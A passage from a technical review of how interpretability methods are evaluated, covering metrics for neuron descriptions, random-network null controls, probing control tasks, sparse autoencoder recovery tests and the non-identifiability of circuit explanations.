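| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the correct description.

Perhaps the most common way to judge a description is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, because the judges never see inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive. The practice continues when language models are the judges. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, bases its interpretability score on showing GPT-4o only the texts that activate a latent most.

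### Halving and doubling the labels

The two tests generalize the pets example. The missing-labels test starts from the correct concept vector and deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until their number roughly doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. After either change, a metric's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, should fall by more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score falls this much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on average over several sets of real neurons and also for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

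The five metrics that passed are IoU, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision at different levels of recall). The table gives the share of real neurons whose score fell, averaged over eight sets from image and language models.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
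| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

The mean activation difference compares a neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the description with its average on the rest.

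Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the description's positive predictions are wrong, so its IoU is 0.5. But its accuracy is 0.999, because it correctly predicts no activation on 9,980 inputs, and its AUROC is 0.9995. This problem matters especially for SAE latents, which activate rarely.

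How badly a metric fails this test depends partly on the cutoff, a drop in score of 0.001. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs. On the final layer of one image classifier, extra labels lowered it by more than 0.001 for only 23% of neurons, but by more than 0.0001 for 99.8%. So the score almost always fell when a description was too broad, but a few labeling errors could hide such a small drop. Recall is worse, because extra labels can never lower it.

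F1 and IoU passed less convincingly than their averages suggest. In the missing-labels test, both fell for only 57% of the final-layer neurons in a scene-classification network. They did almost perfectly on two sets of hidden neurons, but for those neurons Oikarinen, Yan and Weng had defined the correct description as the one with the highest IoU, which favors both metrics.

They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient. A useless metric that passes is easy to invent, such as the smaller of $|a|$ and $|c|$ divided by the larger. Halving or doubling the labels lowers this metric from 1 to about 0.5, so it passes. Yet it would give "wild animal" a perfect score for the pet neuron, because three pictures activate the neuron and three show wild animals.

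A less contrived flaw of cosine similarity is that it depends on the neuron's average activation. Adding 1 to every activation of the pet neuron gives $a=(2,2,2,1,1,1)$. The cosine similarity for "pet" then falls from 1 to 0.89, while that for "animal" rises from 0.71 to 0.95, so the wrong description scores higher. The next layer of a network could cancel the added constant, so it makes no difference to what the neuron does. When the researchers added 1 to all the activations in a bird classifier, cosine similarity could barely pick out the correct descriptions. They recommend Pearson correlation instead, which was unaffected because it subtracts the averages first.

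### High scores for inaccurate descriptions

Correlation passes the tests when it is calculated on a representative sample of inputs, but not when half the sample consists of the inputs that activate the neuron most. Bills and colleagues used the second kind of sample to score GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. The score was the correlation between the activations GPT-4 predicted and the real ones on ten texts, five chosen for high activation and five at random.

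*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Jing Huang and colleagues, explains how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of detecting the error is about 0.5%.

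Huang and colleagues looked for such errors in 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the top 0.6%. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing examples of each description, and checked whether the neuron activated. They also collected texts that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description fitted them. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions with higher original scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), although the scores covered too narrow a range for a strong relationship to show.

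These results refute the claim that the neurons activate on all and only the inputs described. OpenAI made a narrower claim, that a score above 0.8 means the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the shortfall in recall may come from weak activations that the descriptions were never meant to cover. The low precision is harder to explain. Part of the difficulty is vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear exactly which inputs "pizza and related food items" includes.

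They also tested whether the described neurons affect the network's output. GPT-2 completes "They play piano every day, so I believe yesterday they also" with "played". If certain neurons represent verb tense, swapping in their activations from a sentence in another tense should change the tense of the completion. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. None of the metrics in NeuronEval would reveal this failure, because they concern only what activates a neuron.

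### The choice of wrong answers

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran another test on neurons with known concepts, mostly output neurons trained to recognize a particular class or token. They used each score to rate every pairing of a neuron with a concept, then measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the others, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88, and recall reached 0.67. Precision had failed the missing-labels test but reached 0.80 here, almost as high as F1 and IoU at 0.81.

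The averages don't show how much a metric's score depends on the wrong descriptions among the candidates. For the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, recall scored 0.999 when the only candidates were the 1,000 classes. Recall cannot detect that a description is too broad, but none of those classes is a broader version of another, so this flaw did not lower its score. When the researchers added 400 broader categories and neurons corresponding to them, recall fell to 0.08, while correlation fell only to 0.94.

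The check behind *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a popular benchmark, has the same weakness. *CoSy* uses a text-to-image model to generate pictures from a description, then compares the neuron's response to these pictures with its response to ordinary photographs. One of its two scores is the AUROC, here the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a photograph does. On output neurons of four classifiers, the true class name scored 0.98 or 0.99, and a randomly chosen class scored between 0.44 and 0.49. This shows that the score doesn't reward every description, but a random class is rarely close to the true one, so the check barely tests whether the score can distinguish a correct description from a nearly correct one.

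Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs, and a tenth of the photographs show dogs. Images generated from the description "poodle" will activate the neuron more than the photographs without dogs and as much as the photographs with them. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Images generated from the correct description, "dog", will also score 0.95. CoSy's other score, a version of the mean activation difference, also fails to distinguish the two descriptions.

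In the benchmark itself, two description methods, INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, scored between 0.73 and 0.96 on six networks, while MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65. Kopf and colleagues caution that the benchmark may favor INVERT, which chooses its descriptions to maximize the AUROC. They add that MILAN often produces phrases like "white areas", which the image generator may be unable to draw properly, and that this may partly explain its low scores.

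### Combining metrics and checking more inputs

A metric that fails one of the tests can still be useful when combined with one that fails the other. The standard example is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. In the pets example, F1 is 0.8 for "dog", 0.5 for "cat", 0.67 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". Combining recall with the ordinary AUROC does not help, since neither reliably penalizes a description that is too broad.

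Combining recall with precision also saves money, because recall requires ratings only for the inputs that activate the neuron, and a generator can supply the inputs for precision. Generated inputs suit metrics that are insensitive to missing labels, because any photographs in the comparison set that show the same concept are unlabeled. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports an AUROC on generated images and a correlation on real ones. *From Input to Output* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of how well a description covers a latent's activations and how well it excludes other inputs, and requires each to reach 0.8. A description with perfect coverage but only 0.67 on exclusion would have a harmonic mean of 0.8 and still fail.

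Not every such pair works in practice. Recall combined with CoSy's version of the AUROC passed both tests on simulated neurons. On ImageNet neurons, this pair scored 0.89 at ranking the correct descriptions when given true labels, but only 0.008 with labels from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text.

The alternative is to pay for a metric that passes the tests on its own. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that having people label every picture for one description would cost about $600. They reduced this to $0.72 by choosing the most informative pictures and combining the ratings statistically. The raters were wrong 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 of 10,000 pictures show the concept, a rater with that error rate would wrongly mark about 1,300 of the others. The researchers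 corrected for this partly by using SigLIP's estimates.

Of the five methods the researchers compared, Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. MAIA and INVERT both scored about 0.12, although in CoSy, INVERT had matched or beaten CLIP-Dissect on AUROC for five of the six networks. The two studies looked at partly different networks and layers, so the choice of metric may not fully explain the change in ranking. The result for Linear Explanations is also less independent than it looks, because two of the researchers had developed the method, and the version they tested uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions.

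Even a good metric cannot reveal an error if no input in the sample exposes it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" before it in the data, the description "Tom" will get a perfect score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder negative examples, texts that activate a similar latent but not the one under test. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports a related problem, in which 101 latents in one set of annotations shared the description "plural nouns". It proposes testing whether a description can distinguish a latent from those most closely related to it.

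### Scores that need no description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran a different kind of control, using rules that don't use the description. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a text with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the description. On Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE latents, the negative examples averaged 3.6 marks and the positive ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the count for each negative example, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 500 latents, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

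Samples that combine top and random texts contain a similar clue. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top texts first. Predicting high activation throughout those five texts and none in the others gave an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions.

A judge does not necessarily use a clue that is in the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. When Chen gave positive and negative examples the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the Llama model, the only original judge still available, hardly changed. Chen therefore concludes only that the level of such a score is weak evidence for a description, not that published rankings of SAEs or description methods are wrong. Shuffling the descriptions tests more directly whether the judge uses them. On texts cut at random positions,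 a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right description, and 0.013 when it read another latent's.

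## Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A high score is weak evidence for an explanation if the same procedure also scores well where there is nothing to explain. Researchers can check for this with a null control, a system known to lack what the method looks for. They usually use a network with random weights. The weight test for saliency maps compares maps before and after randomization, but with this null control, researchers repeat the entire procedure on the random network. They train new probes or SAEs, describe what they find and score the descriptions. If the scores match those from a trained network, they are not evidence that the trained network learned anything.

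Even in a network that has learned nothing, activations depend on the input, so a finding may describe a random network accurately. Whether that finding is a false alarm depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. By 2019, researchers had found that probes could recover such properties surprisingly well even from randomized networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, although people often take a probe's success as evidence that the network represents the property. Part of the problem is that the probe itself learns. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe can memorize that the activations for "walk" go with the answer "verb" without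 using anything the network represents about grammar.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "walk" might count as a preposition in every sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only memorize them. Hewitt and Liang then measured

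$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task, and another scores 96% and 70%. The second is slightly less accurate but much more selective (a gap of 26 points rather than 7), so its accuracy is stronger evidence about the network. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes of similar accuracy.

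In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks because the best probe for one is a pure memorizer. A control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in real text "love" can be a noun or a verb. Memorizing also works only if the activations reveal which word is present, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. This problem arose in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where the probe reached 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same study suggested the opposite.

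A control is more informative when it targets a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

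The size of the difference matters too. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted human-listed properties of things from a language model's word vectors. On one dataset the score was 0.25 for the real properties, 0.10 for shuffled ones and 0.01 for random noise. That is a clear gap between real and shuffled properties, though they describe the shuffled scores as nearly as high as the real ones. A more damaging control replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might no longer be an animal, and lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether the vectors encode categories, though the drop may have been small partly because most of the other properties stayed correct.

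### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known null control for SAEs. They took Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and, at each size, compared the trained model with three random versions and a control that received noise as input.

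| Version | Vector for each token | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Randomized except embeddings | learned | random, same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Fully randomized | random but fixed | random, same mean and variance as the trained weights |
| Step 0 | the model's own starting values | the model's own starting values |
| Noise control | new random vector at every occurrence | learned |

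They trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. The same model scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test that uses marked tokens.

In many settings, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The overlap was greatest in the larger models, and in the smallest ones the random versions scored lower. The SAEs also often reconstructed the activations of both versions about equally well. The noise control scored close to chance, so the procedure does not give a high score to everything. In the random networks, a latent can at least learn to respond to a particular word, which is impossible in the noise control because the same word gets a different vector each time.

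The SAEs mostly found such latents there. In layer 24 of a network with random weights but learned embeddings, one latent responded to the word "tasks", and its description was about tasks, responsibilities and jobs. To measure how closely a latent is tied to single tokens, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activation over tokens. The entropy is 0 for a latent that responds only to "tasks" and higher for one that responds to many tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Some latents of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had both high entropy and a high description score. In the random versions, descriptions tended to score worse for latents that responded to more tokens.

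Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. By this measure, a latent that responds to unrelated tokens at random would look as abstract as one that responds to every expression of regret. Entropy is therefore useful only together with a check that the latent responds to something coherent.

Scores increased with model size in every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to describe. This is plausible because their SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the activations. That gave the smallest model about 33,000 latents and the largest about 262,000, so only the largest had enough for one per token in the vocabulary of about 50,000. But SAE size can't be the whole explanation, because on the model with a billion parameters, an SAE with only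 2 latents per dimension and 4 active at a time got similar description scores. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, so the similar scores are further evidence against the score, and this evidence doesn't depend on random networks.

### What a random network preserves

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the SAEs described the random networks correctly. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few feature directions, which we can write as $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

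$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same features are active to the same degree. An SAE that recovers these features has found real structure that the network did not learn. For text, this structure can be as simple as which word is present.

Heap and colleagues considered whether a random network might simply pass on sparse structure from its input. They tested this on synthetic data with 512 features, about five active at a time, in 256 dimensions. With a suitable sparsity penalty, SAEs recovered the features of the input almost perfectly. The researchers then passed the data through a small random network. SAEs could represent the network's output only slightly more sparsely than its output for unstructured noise. A random network may therefore add sparse structure of its own as well as pass on what it receives. The experiment doesn't settle which effect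 dominates in a transformer.

The latent for "tasks" does respond to "tasks", but its high score does not show that the network learned to compute anything. The change in the title of Heap and colleagues' paper reflects this distinction. Korznikov and colleagues cite it under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which emphasizes the SAEs. The later title presents the metrics as the problem. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones. The later title fits their evidence better, because the entropy measure did separate trained transformers from random ones using the same SAEs.

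Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that did find differences between trained and random models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that this result differs from theirs because of the data. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so latents that merely track words look meaningful. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the whole position and cannot be identified from a single move. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which is consistent with the lower scores of the smallest random Pythia models. Passing the null control in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a score will pass it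 in a large one.

### Aligning a random network with an algorithm

Causal methods test whether changing an activation changes the output. One of them, distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, checks whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. An alignment map transforms the activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm. The experimenter swaps those coordinates between two inputs, transforms the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. Training adjusts the map to raise this score.

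The original method allows only linear maps, essentially rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced them with invertible neural networks. One task was to complete sentences about two friends, such as Juana and Kristi, one of whom gives a mango to the other. The missing last word is the name of the friend who receives it, and the algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names. A nonlinear map matched Pythia models with random weights to this algorithm with 100% accuracy, although those models cannot do the task. On a simpler task, which asks whether the vectors are equal in both of two pairs or in neither, the accuracy for small random networks was over 80%.

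Sutter and colleagues also proved that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
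- The network solves the task.

The map itself can carry out the algorithm. Because the activations preserve all the information about the input, the map can compute both names and their order from them. After a swap, it can select activations that make the network output the required name, and the third condition ensures that such activations exist. The network only has to keep different inputs distinguishable and be able to produce the answers.

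The theorem's fifth condition excludes ordinary random networks, so the evidence about them comes from the experiments, not the theorem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is imprecise in crediting Sutter and colleagues with a proof about random networks. The theorem also doesn't establish whether anyone can find the map by training. The nonlinear maps stayed near 50% for one algorithm, in which a variable copies the first vector of the simpler task. On the sentence task, a map also failed when tested on names absent from its training data. Holding out names is thus a useful control, provided that maps for networks that can do the task succeed on new names.

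These results refute the claim that a perfect alignment score shows that a network carries out an algorithm, no matter which map produced the score. They are much weaker evidence against scores from linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training, whereas a map with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also compute part of the algorithm themselves. Restricting the map to linear functions also assumes that networks store information linearly, so the method cannot provide evidence for that assumption.

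### Many circuits for one behavior

A related difficulty is that many different explanations can fit a network that has learned something. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network deleted, and on average 536 ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates. They also found 159 perfect alignments between two candidate algorithms and groups of neurons.

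One source of this variety is the choice of threshold. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true" and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5, and both readings fit all its activations.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 in networks with hidden layers of two neurons to 910,000 in networks with hidden layers of five. Some of these differ only trivially, because the count treats a circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection as separate explanations. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but did not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in random networks that happened to compute a gate. Those networks are not null controls, because they do compute the gate.

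In a known-answer test, a method can return a circuit other than the planted one and still explain the behavior perfectly by the usual criterion. A strictness loss like InterpBench's makes this less likely. If the criterion is only that the circuit reproduces the behavior, a pass is weak evidence that the method found the planted mechanism.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses stricter criteria. It introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of six published circuits, the ones that researchers had hard-coded into a model met these criteria, while the ones discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The hard-coded circuits show that a correct circuit can pass, but not why the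 discovered ones fell short. The discovered circuits may be wrong, or trained transformers may not confine a task to a well-defined part of the network.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in emotional situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the situations. The researchers had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran, and with that many tests, some will succeed by chance.

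*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this mistake on purpose with a version of BERT that has random weights. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the paper looks for correlations between directions in the activations and whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual threshold of $p<0.05$, as about ten would in 200 such tests on pure noise. A standard correction for multiple testing removes these findings, but it doesn't explain why a simple probe also predicted the reviews better than chance. The probe probably relied on information about the words, which the random network passes along.

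The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. If $T$ is the method's score on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are its scores on $B$ random networks, then

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of } T_b \text{ that are at least } T}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match or beat the trained network, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

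The paper's appendix applies this test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. On sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage grew in later layers and the 1,000 sentences used may be too few to detect a moderate advantage. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

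In the remaining experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The random networks kept the learned embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance ($R^2\approx0.45$), which fell to about 38% by the last layer of the random networks. Probes on the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above those on the random networks. This comparison cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the model learns to encode space beyond what is in its embeddings. A model whose layers passed the embeddings along unchanged would still score about 45% at the end and easily beat the random networks. To support the conclusion, the final layers would also need to beat the embeddings.

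The choice of null therefore determines what a significant result means. Besides full randomization, the paper suggests randomizing one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels and using partly trained versions of the network. It also separates four kinds of failure that people tend to group together:

- Estimation error, where the result depends on the particular sample or random seed, or on an uncorrected search through many hypotheses.
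- Misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when someone shows that a probe can read a property and concludes that the network computes it.

The random BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. The results of Heap and colleagues mainly reflect a mismatch, and those of Méloux and colleagues reflect non-identifiability. Null controls expose mismatches well, but they can't resolve non-identifiability, because every competing explanation may beat the random-network baseline.

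A small example from the paper shows how interventions can rule out incomplete circuits. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the behavior, and preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them because they are the same size. But if we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving the circuit that contains both. Here we know in advance which components to change, but finding the right interventions is an open problem in a large network, where one component may back up another only on certain inputs.

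## Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

Null controls show that an SAE can score well on a network that has learned nothing. Unlike null controls, tests on synthetic activations can show whether an SAE finds features that are really there.

### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active in each sample, with strengths that varied around 1. Earlier synthetic tests typically used dictionaries with about two features per dimension. This test used 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models are often that large.

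In one version of the data, every feature is active in 1 of 160 samples. In the other, the frequencies range from about 1 in 16 samples to about 3 in a million, which imitates the long tail of rare features in real models. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with 20 active on average, both matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8.

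The four SAE architectures differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the 20 largest coefficients in every sample. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so the number per sample varies around an average of 20. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The Matryoshka SAE is a BatchTopK SAE that is also trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of its dictionary alone, which encourages common features to appear there.

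| Architecture | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% (3 features) | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67% of the variance in the first version and 71% in the second. Korznikov and colleagues consider this reasonably good, since SAEs on real activations reach about 80%. But the synthetic data contain no noise, so the true features would explain essentially all of the variance, and anyone who knew this could tell from the scores that the SAEs had missed something. Nobody knows how much variance the true features of a real model would explain, so a similar score on a real model could easily be mistaken for success.

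### One architecture passes

The study's first abstract, from February 2026, said that SAEs recover only 9% of the true features and "fail at their core task". That version reported TopK's success in an appendix. The ICML 2026 abstract says instead that three of four architectures recover 7–9%, and concludes that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

The revised conclusion fits the evidence much better. The three failures refute the claim that any SAE with the right size and sparsity will recover the features of sparse data, while TopK's result refutes the claim that SAEs in general cannot.

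Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded only because the data were so simple. They base this on a real language model, where a TopK SAE scored about the same as versions with random parts. But this shows only that the scores don't distinguish the versions, so the fully trained SAE may still have found the model's features. It is also inconsistent to dismiss a pass because the data are artificial while accepting failures on the same data as evidence, unless whatever caused the failures is also present in real data.

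Nobody has established why BatchTopK failed so badly. Its flexible limit should suit these data, since the number of active features varies from sample to sample, usually between about 15 and 25, so training probably led it to a poor solution. One could check this by training a BatchTopK SAE from the finished weights of the TopK SAE. If it kept the correct directions, the fault would lie in the training rather than the architecture. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes a similar problem in SAEs trained with limited computing power. Their reconstruction can look finished while the agreement between their decoder directions in different runs is within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries.

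### Is the task solvable?

A failure counts against a method only if the task is possible. Korznikov and colleagues do not calculate whether theirs is, but compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides a rule of thumb. Finding $k$ active features among $N$ takes roughly $k\ln(N/k)$ measurements, which here means dimensions:

$$20\times\ln\frac{3200}{20}\approx 101.5$$

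The data have 100 dimensions, so the task is borderline. The rule is rough because it omits a constant that depends on the method. It also assumes the feature directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them.

Another criterion, the dictionary's spark, is more encouraging. The spark is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out. As *Complete or Sparse* (2026) explains, a solution with $k$ active features is unique if the spark is greater than $2k$. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are independent, but 101 never are, so the spark is 101, well above the 40 required for $k=20$. This means no other set of 20 or fewer features could produce the same sample. But uniqueness doesn't provide a practical way to find the right set among the roughly $5\times10^{51}$ sets of 20 features.

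When the frequencies were equal, TopK found nearly all the directions, so the other three architectures failed at a task that an SAE can do.

No method has done the same for the long-tailed data. The best result, 43%, could reflect a limit of TopK or of the data. It is also less bad than it sounds, because the SAEs missed the rarer features, according to Korznikov and colleagues. If TopK found exactly the most frequent 43%, it missed only features that are active less than about once in 1,100 samples. The features it found would account for almost 99% of activations, and an average sample would contain 0.3 features that it missed. By the same calculation, BatchTopK's 9% would account for about 60% of activations, and an average sample would contain about eight features that it missed.

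Learning a feature that occurs three times in a million samples barely improves an SAE's reconstruction of its input. But missing such features matters to someone looking for a rare, dangerous behavior. If training TopK on many more samples moved the cutoff toward rarer features, that would show that a shortage of examples is part of what limits it.

Proofs that recovery is possible depend on assumptions that may not hold for a given dataset. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that data can determine the features even when there are more features than dimensions, but only under certain conditions, including a limit on how many features each sample contains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that such guarantees must be checked for each distribution of features, and that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the assumptions fail.

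### Partly random autoencoders on real models

The true features of real language models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. In the frozen-decoder version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In the frozen-encoder version, they fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained the thresholds and decoder. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction could move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above.

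The researchers used three tests besides reconstruction. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a latent and then predicted which of 100 passages activate it. Guessing would be right half the time. For probing, a simple classifier had to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single latent. For editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

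In the table for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the best partly random version scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The best partly random version was not the same one for all three measures.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
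|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

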